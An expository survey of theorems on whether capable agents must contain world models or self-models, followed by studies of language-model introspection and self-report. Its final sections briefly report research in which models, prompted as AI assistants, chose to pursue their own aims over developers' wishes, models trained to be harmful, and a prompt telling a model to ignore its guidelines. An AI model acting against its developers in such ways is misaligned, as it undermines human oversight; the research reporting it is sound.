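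The proof uses only this small set of either-or goals for each transition, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets would work too. Using so few goals makes the theorem stronger, because it assumes less about the agent, but also makes the result less surprising. An agent that chooses well between "seven or fewer" and "more than seven" is in effect correctly answering a question about the lever's probability. A robot could be excellent at errands and poor at such bets, and the theorem would not apply to it. "General" in the paper's title therefore refers to a particular kind of competence, which many systems that people call general may lack.

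### Agents with only immediate goals

The second theorem concerns agents that pursue only goals they must reach on the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

Suppose the agent's goal is to have the door open on the next step, and it can pull either of two levers. If it pulls the left one, we learn that the left lever is at least as likely to work as the right one. The probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01, or they might be equal. The proof uses the equal case, because if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal and the probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1.

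The claim that general agents need world models therefore has a definite boundary. As with the hollow cube that Lakatos's pupils discussed, the reason for the boundary comes from the mathematics rather than from a wish to exclude a machine that seems to contradict the claim.

The team also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on random sequences of 500 to 10,000 steps, then used a simplified version of the procedure to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, so the method can work in cases the proof doesn't cover. But these agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows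 that the method can recover an existing model. It doesn't provide independent evidence that agents trained without a world model develop one.

### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin whenever it faced an either-or goal would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the lever. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. The limit on the error is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.10 for a perfect agent and 25 pulls of an even-odds lever.

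Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Hardly anyone would set the goal "seven or fewer openings in 25 pulls", which covers 726,206 different sequences of results. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures.

In the third extension, the result still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look identical to it. Because the goals have no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever as often as it needs to. It needs knowledge only for its first choice. The goals are still about the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty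 for slowness might also make the theorem false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and requires only that it do well on average. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If it does nearly as well as the best possible bettor, it must usually pick the more likely outcome when the odds are clearly uneven. Nayebi calls whatever allows it to do this a minimal predictive world model. But he also proves that these bets don't generally reveal the probabilities behind them. Someone who bets on rain at even odds makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, researchers have to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

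A simple example illustrates his theorem about memory. A robot faces a closed drawer after seeing someone either put a key inside or walk away with it. Suppose the chance of finding the key is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it makes the same bet about whether the key is there and wins half the time on average. The best possible result is 90%, so the robot falls short by 44% of that. Any robot that does much better must remember something that distinguishes the two cases.

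In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that moves between environments without being told which one it is in. They prove that if two environments demand different actions in the same state, and the agent has to pass through that state to do well, its memory must usually differ between them. For example, a driver at an empty junction has to remember whether people in this country drive on the left. But if the same action works either way, such as stopping at a red light, the theorem doesn't require the driver to remember this.

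This alone doesn't mean that anyone could read the transition probabilities from the agent's memory. Yamin and colleagues reach that conclusion by adding a set of probe goals whose values depend on what happens one step later. They then assume that the memory holds enough information to predict those values, an assumption that already contains much of the conclusion.

### Recoverable from behavior or represented inside?

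Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, the rule that links goals and histories to actions, encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan, or that it knows anything about the world in a deeper sense.

An agent built from a printed table for the paper's test environment would illustrate the difference. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and 25 values of k for each, making 50,000 either-or goals. Someone who knew the environment could write the correct first move beside each goal and add a routine for getting from any state to any other. The agent would then do well on all the goals that the proof uses. Anyone could recover the transition probabilities from the table by finding where the move changes in each group of 25 rows.

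One could say that the table represents the probabilities in an inefficient notation, much as the height of a column of mercury represents a temperature, or that it doesn't represent them, because the machine reads one row at a time and never uses the pattern across rows. The theorem holds either way. It shows that whoever filled in the table had to obtain as much information as a world model contains, and that a learning system would have to as well. This matters for predicting how hard general agents will be to train, but it doesn't establish what goes on inside them.

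Some researchers look for world models more directly, by searching a neural network's internal activity for something that corresponds to the state of the world. They then change what they find and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that this may be circular, because requiring the agent to adapt properly to such changes comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model of the world. They also admit that their own method can miss an excellent model if the agent plans badly with it, because the agent's choices would then be a poor guide to what it had learned.

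The theorem counts against Brooks, for agents that meet its conditions, if he meant that a capable agent can avoid learning how its environment works. If he meant only that the agent needs no explicit representation to consult, the printed table supports him. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They would have been widening the ingredient if they had called the table's contents a model only after Brooks produced the table. But they defined the term in advance, and by their definition an agent can be perfect at immediate goals without having a model.

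### Models supplied by an observer

Virgo and colleagues defend Conant and Ashby's idea in a different way. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and once it is working properly, the room is always between 19 and 24 degrees while the heater is on and between 20 and 25 while it is off. An observer can then interpret the thermostat as "believing" that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees whenever the heater is on. When the heater switches off, the attributed belief changes in a way that is consistent with what the thermostat has just sensed.

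Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way, as updating beliefs about its environment and, according to those beliefs, meeting its goals. The converse also holds, so having a model in this sense is equivalent to being a good regulator. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense, but it has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes and amounts to assuming that all is well. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't think anyone has to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would follow what she actually knows about the case.

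This does broaden what counts as the ingredient. A robot that keeps its left side against a hotel wall is a good regulator of its distance from the wall, so an observer can say that it has a model of the hotel. The defender of maps in the earlier example could have used this theorem to protect her claim from refutation by any possible robot.

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems to study how behavior arises, have made many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Any theorem that attributes a model to every good regulator has to account for these agents. Virgo and colleagues prefer to say that models can be more or less trivial, depending on how closely an agent's internal states are tied to its environment, than to add assumptions that exclude such agents. They also hold that an observer has to decide what counts as the agent and what it is trying to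 do, so the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

Virgo and colleagues make the change openly, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers must begin by building a model. Their notion of a model also comes from earlier work on interpreting physical systems as reasoners, so it is somewhat independent of the counterexamples. But the theorem makes no falsifiable prediction about regulators. It might support one if someone found a measure of how nontrivial a model is, and then claimed that every agent able to do a certain task must score above some level. Virgo and colleagues think there is much more to say about this, but they offer no such measure.

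### What the tasks never test

Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. If two situations call for the same action under every goal in the family, an agent can treat them alike and still perform perfectly. He writes that "Necessity is task-relative". The same holds for distinctions about the agent itself.

Suppose a robot's environment state includes its battery level, and some of the robot's goals depend on that level. If the robot meets the other conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, the theorem implies that its policy encodes how its actions drain the battery. This is information about the robot, but the robot can treat the battery like any other object in the room. The recovered model also describes the effects of each action the robot might take, so it comes close to having an action tag, though Michael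 Timothy Bennett's theorems about such tags rest on other assumptions. These results don't require the robot to represent itself as a particular thing in the world unless some goal depends on its doing so.

Anyone who wants to prove that reasoning requires a self-model must therefore include tasks in which facts about the reasoner affect success. Direct questions about the reasoner would make the proof too easy, as they did with Bakshi's test. But facts about the reasoner can matter even in number theory, where the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. For example, a prover that only has time to try either an algebraic or a geometric approach before a deadline could do better by knowing its own strengths.

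## Proofs that certain tasks require a self

In *No Selves, No Consciousness* (2026), Michael Timothy Bennett sets tasks in which facts about the agent affect success. The agent has to know whether it caused what it just saw, how a listener understands it, or how to make others trust it. Bennett claims to prove that each task requires a particular kind of self. He argues elsewhere that consciousness like ours requires the same selves, but the theorems concern behavior, so we can judge them without settling anything about consciousness.

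### Three orders of self

A first-order self is the action tag, which Bennett defines as a statement that holds in every episode the agent caused and in none that it merely watched. If several statements qualify, he picks the one that leaves the most possibilities open.

A second-order self is an agent's model of how someone else models it. For example, Alice's second-order self is what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice intends. A third-order self adds another round, so it is what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice intends.

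In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) use animals to illustrate three orders of self. A housefly needs a first-order self to tell whether it moved or its surroundings did. A raven has a second-order self if it pretends to hide food in one place while a rival watches, then moves the food once the rival can't see. They attribute third-order selves to humans and perhaps to Australian magpies.

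### Remembering who did it

Theorem 2 in Bennett's paper concerns agents that choose their actions based on an internal state. If such an agent does better by responding differently to events it caused and events it only observed, even when the two look alike, its state must encode the difference.

Bennett and colleagues show why with an example. Bob has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it rains, so he infers rain from the coat. If he forces her to wear it, the coat is no longer evidence about the weather. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and Bob forced her on half of the occasions when she wore the coat. If he remembers only that she wore it, his best strategy is to bet on rain every time, which wins 65% of his bets. If he also remembers whether he forced her, he can bet against rain when he did and on rain when he didn't, and win 85%.

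The theorem is close to a truth of logic, because an agent whose state is the same in both cases will act the same in both. A single bit of memory is enough to make the states differ, and no engineer has to build it in. Bennett (2023), in *Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness*, examined a formal model of intelligence that makes maximally accurate inferences while "presupposing no explicit representation of intervention". An older paper, *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014), gave a similar tag a much larger role, holding that a person without it would lack a sense of unity and agency and would experience her life as a film with no protagonist. Theorem 2 is much weaker, because the extra bit lets Bob win his bets whether or not he has any such sense.

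### The listener who may flip the message

In Theorem 4, a speaker has to convey a 0 or a 1 to a listener. Half of all listeners take the signal literally and half reverse it, and the speaker doesn't know which kind of listener it has. Before the real message, the speaker may send one test signal and see how the listener reads it.

A speaker that ignores the reply can't beat chance. If it sends the true bit with probability q and the opposite bit otherwise, its chance of success is

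½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

A speaker that uses the reply can succeed every time by following two lines:

1. Send 0 and note the reply.
2. If the reply was 0, send the true bit. If it was 1, send the opposite.

| Listener | True bit | Reply to the probe | Final signal | What the listener reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

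So far the theorem is correct, but Bennett ends it by claiming that using the reply "requires a second-order self state". Anyone can check this claim against the two-line rule without reading the full proofs, which are in a supplement, because a valid proof from true premises can't have a false conclusion.

At one point Bennett describes a second-order self as a model of how the audience interprets test signals. By that description the rule has a second-order self, because it stores the reply. So does a network port that detects a crossed cable and swaps its connections to compensate, which would give the port the kind of self that Bennett and colleagues attribute to ravens and cats.

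His formal definition is stricter and requires a model of how the listener models the speaker. The listener in this game only copies or reverses a bit, and the rule stores nothing about the speaker. The rule is therefore a counterexample under this definition, so the theorem's last step fails.

Bennett calls the task "Gricean report", after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that to mean something is to intend your listener to recognize that intention. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) describes a speaker as Gricean even though it only predicts a literal listener, which has no picture of the speaker at all. That is less than the second-order self Grice's definition seems to call for. Suppose a blue circle and a blue square are on a table, and the speaker wants the listener to pick the circle. The speaker can say only "blue", which leaves the listener with even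 odds, or "circle", which leaves no doubt. If both words take the same effort to say, the model's speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue". Even if Grice meant something richer, the flipping game doesn't test for it.

### How Bennett might answer

Bennett and colleagues distinguish organisms that learn from those whose behavior natural selection has fixed, such as a bacterium that responds to glucose. Bennett could say that the two-line rule is fixed in the same way, and that the second-order self belongs to the programmer who wrote it. He drew this distinction before publishing the theorem, so he wouldn't be inventing it to escape a counterexample. But it would restrict the theorem to speakers that discover the rule themselves.

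A program can find the right rule by trial and error, without ever modeling anyone's view of the program. With the probe fixed at 0, there are four combinations of true bit and reply, and two possible signals for each, which makes sixteen rules. Only one always works. A program that played twenty games with each rule and discarded any that failed would almost always be left with the right one.

Bennett and colleagues also sketch a proof that a learner of the right kind will acquire a self of any order, provided that its vocabulary can express that self and it has an incentive to form it. They count the incentive as present when the organism must learn that self to remain fit. The proof therefore can't settle whether the flipping game gives a speaker this incentive, which is the question in dispute.

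In his closing discussion, Bennett describes the theorems more modestly, writing that they show only that without these selves "certain signatures can be faked or can be missed". This greatly weakens the necessity claim. If a system with no second-order self can fake a signature by behaving in the right way, then the behavior doesn't require a second-order self.

### What probing achieves in simulation

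Bennett's second simulation is a larger version of the flipping game. The speaker must communicate one symbol to a listener who scrambles an alphabet of four to eight symbols with one of several random rearrangements. The figures are average success rates, and the speakers that probe get two probes.

| Speaker | Same scrambling throughout | Scrambling redrawn each round |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no probes and assumes the scrambling seen in training | 0.185 | 0.282 |
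| Picks its probes at random | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| Picks the most informative probes | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Knows the scrambling | 0.961 | 0.959 |

The speaker that never probes does a little better when the scrambling changes, because the scrambling is occasionally the one it assumed. Probing helps a great deal. With six symbols, two different probes can produce thirty pairs of replies, usually enough to identify one rearrangement from a short list.

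None of this bears on whether a second-order self is necessary. Bennett designed all four strategies himself and didn't measure a second-order self in any of them. The best prober keeps probabilities for the different rearrangements, so it models the listener but doesn't need to model itself. Bennett does say that he would have counted it as a failure if probing had done much worse than knowing the scrambling, or if passive signaling had done as well as probing. Either result would have counted against the claim that probing works, but a critic who doubts the need for second-order selves would have predicted the same results he got. To test necessity, researchers would have to let many different programs learn the game and then check the successful ones for a second-order self, using a method that doesn't rely on their success.

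### Binding oneself to earn trust

Theorem 5 is about a player who would gain by cheating anyone who trusted it. Suppose an honest deal pays each side 1, a cheat gets 2 and leaves the victim with −1, and refusing to deal pays both 0. The other player foresees the cheating and refuses. Suppose the first player can instead pay 0.3 in advance to remove its option to cheat, perhaps by putting the goods in escrow. The other player no longer has a reason to refuse, and the first ends up with 0.7 instead of 0. Bennett states that such a trusting outcome exists whenever removing the option costs less than 1.

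Bennett adds that the binding move requires a third-order self. But a program with the single instruction "always pay to bind" makes the move and earns the trust without representing what anyone thinks about anyone. When he introduces the matching simulation, he writes that a third-order self implies the ability to bind oneself. This would make the self sufficient for binding, but the theorem requires it to be necessary.

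The third simulation calculates what rational players would do under randomly drawn payoffs. If the first player stays silent or makes a promise without giving up any payoff, the second never trusts it. If the first player can give up some payoff to bind itself, the trust rate is 0.442 for one round and 0.950 for five, because the benefits accumulate while the player gives up that payoff only once. These figures measure the effect of binding, and Bennett didn't compare players that had third-order selves with players that lacked them.

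In a variant of the simulation, some players keep their promises and others sometimes lie, so a promise is evidence of which kind of player made it. Promises alone produced trust at a rate of 0.633 in this variant, so trust doesn't always require binding, let alone a third-order self. Bennett had allowed for this by limiting his stated test to the basic game, where players have no such information about each other.

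### What the proofs assume

Nayebi's theorems show what an agent must remember to bet well, and he compares their assumptions with those of Bennett's wider framework. Bennett reasons about how a rule learned on one task carries over to larger tasks that contain it. According to Nayebi, this requires additional assumptions about exchangeability (roughly, that the order of the cases doesn't matter), what the agent can represent, and its incentives. Nayebi's theorems assume only a good average score on the bets. He points out that Bennett's framework has no direct counterpart to his numerical limits on an agent's errors, or to his results for agents that can't see the full state of the world.

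Nayebi is describing a rival approach, but the difference matters for testing. Researchers can measure how well an agent bets, but it is hard to see how they could establish that its fitness requires a self without assuming what the theorem is supposed to prove. Nayebi's method, applied to the flipping game, would show that any speaker who does much better than chance must be in a different internal state after a reply of 0 than after a reply of 1. Theorem 4 establishes the same thing before its last sentence, and Nayebi would simply call it memory.

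### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give self-prediction a central role. Standard theories of learning treat an agent as separate from the world it predicts. This causes trouble when several agents learn at once, because each is part of the world the others are trying to predict. Meulemans and colleagues therefore describe agents that form beliefs about whole universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions along with what they will observe.

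An agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. A copy that regards its choice as independent of the other's will defect, since it gets 2 more points by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. A copy that expects the other to match its choice with probability p expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

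Meulemans and colleagues mostly claim that self-predicting agents have an advantage. When agents are similar, those that take the similarity into account predict more accurately on average. They also prove that if the true universe is among those the agents consider, the agents will settle into a pattern in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs. The proof shows how self-predicting agents will behave, but not whether other agents could do as well.

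The abstract comes closest to a necessity claim when it describes forms of cooperation "unattainable by classical decoupled agents". But this rules out only agents that treat their own choices as separate from the world. Two copies of a program that always cooperates will also cooperate, without predicting anything. Meulemans and colleagues could fairly reply that they meant agents that pursue their own reward, since their definitions assume this from the start.

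Bennett recognizes much of his own earlier work in this framework but argues that self-prediction is not enough. A system could predict itself and still fail to separate its actions from its observations, make itself understood, or bind itself.

### Why richer ingredients are harder to prove

The proofs that succeed here all reason from behavior. If doing well requires acting differently in two situations, the agent's internal state must differ between them. But agents that behave identically can differ in what their states represent and how they organize those states, so this reasoning can't establish that one of the states is a model of the agent as seen by others. Theorem 2 is secure because it requires only that the states differ. The proof of Theorem 4 also establishes a difference, but it doesn't support the richer interpretation Bennett gives that difference.

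A bigger task doesn't necessarily require more of a self. Suppose the listener scrambles all 26 letters of the alphabet, which it can do in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. A speaker allowed enough probes could send each letter once and write down what comes back. It would only need a longer list than the two-line rule.

A better task would make the listener's reaction depend on its opinion of the speaker. For example, the listener might take signals literally until it catches the speaker in an error, then reverse every signal after that. One could then prove that a successful speaker's memory must differ according to whether it has lost the listener's trust. This is information about how the speaker appears to someone else, which is much closer to what the raven seems to have. But the speaker could still store it as a fact about the listener, "this one now reverses signals", with no reference to itself.

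A theorist could limit the speaker's memory so that it can't keep a separate entry for every situation, but would then have to prove that every program that does the task within that limit contains a self, which is much harder. It is easier to assume the rich ingredient, as with the incentive condition, but then the theorem is no evidence that the task requires it.

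## Whether language models lack a self-model, and how one could tell

A single counterexample would refute the strict claim that open-ended reasoning requires a self-model, and language models are the obvious candidates. They answer questions about chemistry and law, write programs and work through proofs, and they learned much of this by predicting the next piece of text. Some defenders would deny that this is open-ended reasoning. Even if they grant that it is, a critic still has to show that the models have no self-model, which is hard because nobody has labeled the billions of adjustable numbers inside them. Researchers can look for a self-model by asking a model about itself, giving it tasks that self-knowledge would help with, or examining the activity inside the network.

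### What models say about themselves

A critic might quote a chatbot's statement that it has no inner self. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where such sentences come from. Developers first train a base model to predict an enormous amount of text. They then train it on a much smaller set of example dialogues, and after that on judgments about which of two answers is better. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in a collection close to the one used for OLMo 2's base model, but roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues, which people selected. Pythia, a model whose training text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations. Šekrst checked all 62 and judged them accidental.

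The finished OLMo 2 model's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it denied it 23 times out of 25. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it gave 15 denials and 9 affirmations, and when told to ignore its guidelines, it affirmed 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day 24 times out of 25. Šekrst concludes that denials learned in training are no better as evidence than affirmations learned the same way, so neither critics nor defenders can rely on either.

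Šekrst also holds that a system with a stable self-model would answer such a question the same way in every setting. At most, this applies to a situated self-model, meaning the system's representation of itself as a particular thing in the world. A model could have accurate information about which chemistry questions it will get wrong and still give inconsistent answers about consciousness. The models in the study were also small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

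Even a true self-report may not show that a model has inspected itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer just because it learned to in training. Lindsey therefore requires that a self-description be grounded, meaning that it would change if the model's internal state were different.

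Some self-reports change when the model changes. In earlier work that Lindsey reviews, researchers trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models whose further training had made them more harmful also rated themselves as more harmful. But the paper attributes the harmful behavior and the self-ratings to one shared state, and such a correlation doesn't show that one contains information about the other. A model that has learned to answer like a villain may also answer questions about itself that way.

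### Games that reward self-knowledge

In 2024 Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to Lindsey, several models of the time were fairly good at predicting their own outputs, but did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow.

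In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), Ackerman tests models through their decisions instead of asking them to describe themselves, an approach borrowed from experiments that let an animal skip a trial when it is unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions, and the model learns how often the teammate is right. The model can then answer each new question itself or hand it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible as a team. Ackerman had already tested the model on these questions, so he could check whether it handed over the ones it tended to get wrong.

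A model might also hand over questions because they would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore statistically controlled for features such as topic, length and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured the remaining relationship between the model's decisions and its earlier results as a partial correlation, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

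Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest value was 0.3. Comparing the decisions with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers raised it to nearly 0.5. Superficial signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions just as well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

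A model can do badly at this game for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Some models rarely passed a question to their teammate, even one that had been right every time, and Ackerman thinks this may explain GPT-5's poor result. He also worries that developers may have trained some models to recognize the types of question they are bad at, in which case success wouldn't require introspection. This second problem matters less for the necessity claim, because a competence model counts wherever its information came from. A language model that had memorized a list of its weak subjects would have one.

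In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, he tells a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have answered. Models sometimes change their answers without being told they were wrong, so he also ran a version in which he told the model only that its earlier response had been lost. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 50% in the real game. It gains 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so its score is 30/80, or 0.375.

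The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman checked whether they might have been guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of questions that none of these explanations could account for. Even for these models, a simpler mechanism is possible. The network may compute its most probable answer as usual and then lower that answer's probability because the prompt asks for a different one. This uses information about the answer the model would otherwise give, but it is much more limited than the self-knowledge a student uses when she reviews her weak subjects.

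### Signals inside the network

Researchers who can read a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, can change a signal and test whether behavior changes too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested confidence this way in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an option not to answer. It declined 56.6% of them. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in its answer in the first round predicted when it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty. This suggests that the confidence signal contains more than a general estimate of difficulty.

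The team then turned to Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations separately over 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was less so, all answered correctly. They could then add or subtract the difference between the two averages while the model worked on new questions.

| | Pushed toward low confidence | Pushed toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
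| Declined to answer | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 14% | 43% |

The change had a much larger effect on whether the model answered than on how well it answered. This signal seems to matter little if the domain is only answering questions, but it matters a great deal if the domain includes knowing when not to answer. Kumaran and colleagues changed the signal's level but didn't remove it, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without it.

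It is also unclear whether confidence in this sense reflects what a model knows. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Gemma 4 31B, in which the confidence the model reported followed its commitment to an answer more closely than whether the answer was right. A model could therefore report high confidence because it is committed to an answer, without being a good judge of its own knowledge.

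Lindsey tested whether models can report on their own activity. He recorded a model's activations while asking it about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while telling it that someone might be injecting thoughts and asking whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions.

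Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to the action tag, the state that separates what a system did from what it observed. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the answer was an accident. But if he added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the forced answer, it more often said it had meant it. Adding the pattern afterwards had no such effect. The model's answer about its intention therefore seems to depend on a trace of what it was about to say, and that trace can be wrong.

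The experiments concern different senses of "self-model", and most have a rival explanation.

| Result | Sense of self-model | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disowning a forced word (Lindsey) | Action tag | The model partly recalculates which word would have fitted |
| Handing over questions it would miss (Ackerman) | Competence model | Signs of difficulty that the controls missed |
| Avoiding an answer it can't see (Ackerman) | Competence model | Erratic answers or implausible choices, except in three models |
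| Declining when confidence is low (Kumaran and colleagues) | Competence model | Commitment to an answer, with little information about whether it is right |
| Noticing an injected concept (Lindsey) | None of the three exactly | A narrow detector of unusual activity |
| Calling itself an AI (Šekrst) | Situated self-model | Example dialogues that people selected |

Language models are poor candidates for refuting the claim that reasoning requires an action tag, and doubtful ones for refuting the claim that it requires a competence model. They are better candidates for refuting the claim that it requires a situated self-model, because the evidence that they have one comes mostly from the text they produce.

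### How much a negative result is worth

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how easily a test can miss an ability that a model has. The researchers repeated the injection test on Gemma 3 27B. The base model claimed to notice an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers were uninformative. The finished model made no false claims but noticed only 10.8% of injections at the strength they used. The researchers then removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, which they suspected also made the model deny having thoughts. After that, it noticed 63.8% of injections, and its false claims rose only to 7.3%. The model already had much of this ability before the change, but it usually answered no. The researchers also found parts of the network that produce "no" by default and other parts that can override them.

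A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a system has a self-model. Let s be the share of self-models that the test catches, and f the share of systems without one that it wrongly reports as having one. After a negative result, the probability that a self-model is present is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose 50% of systems have a self-model (p), and a test detects 90% of self-models (s) but wrongly reports one in 5% of the systems without one (f). Out of 200 systems, 100 have a self-model, and the test misses 10 of them. The other 100 don't have one, and the test gives a negative result for 95. So 10 of the 105 negative results are wrong, or about 10%. If the test detects only half of all self-models, it misses 50, and 50 of the 145 negative results are wrong, or about 34%.

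| Share of self-models the test catches | Chance one is present after a negative result, starting from 50% | The same, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 34% | 68% |
| 20% | 46% | 77% |

The right-hand column describes a defender who was fairly confident before the test. If she is still 68% confident after a negative result from a weak test, she isn't moving the goalposts, because that figure follows from her starting confidence and the weakness of the test. But she should say beforehand how good she thinks the test is, or she can always call it weak after it goes against her. A positive result from the same test would be more informative, raising the probability from 50% to about 91%.

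Lindsey's 20% is the share of trials in which one model succeeded, whereas s is the share of systems with a self-model that the test would identify, so the 20% can't simply replace s in this formula. If each trial had an independent 20% chance of success, a model with the same ability as Opus 4.1 would fail twenty times in a row only about 1% of the time, and repeating the test would solve the problem. But if training has made a model answer no by default, it will tend to do so in every trial, and repetition won't help much.

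Estimating s properly requires systems already known to have a self-model, just as doctors check a blood test on patients whose illness they have confirmed by other means. No such collection of language models exists, but researchers might be able to make one. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five conceptions of themselves, with 1,200 short dialogues for each. The researchers filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or an action, so a model couldn't copy its later behavior from the dialogues. If models with different self-conceptions then behave differently, the training probably changed more than their answers to questions about identity. Other researchers could use those models to measure how often a test for a situated self-model detects the difference.

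### Keeping text about AI out of training

Even a perfect test for a self-model wouldn't show that a capable model needed one to reason. People often write about themselves, so a model trained on their writing might develop a self-model that contributes nothing to its reasoning. To find out whether the self-model matters, researchers have to change it and see how the reasoning is affected.

One approach is to remove from the training data the material from which a model could learn what it is. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the main training data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. The filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven tests of ability, and the unfiltered one averaged 0.49. The two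 scored the same on general knowledge and school mathematics. The largest gap was on a test of handling individual letters, where the filtered model scored 0.28 and the unfiltered one 0.33.

This may be weaker evidence than it looks that a model can do without information about what it is. Before these tests, both models had gone through later stages of training, which included 2.15 million conversations that could have taught the filtered model to speak as an AI assistant. The filter was also designed to keep basic knowledge about AI.

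Tice and colleagues studied how training text about AI affects a model's behavior. Before the later training, they gave both models scenarios in which an AI assistant could either act as its developers wished or pursue its own aims. The unfiltered model chose to pursue its own aims 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%, so training text about AI does affect how a model acts when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. However, neither these scenarios nor the team's personality tests measured how accurately a model represents itself, so the study leaves open whether the filtered model had less self-knowledge.

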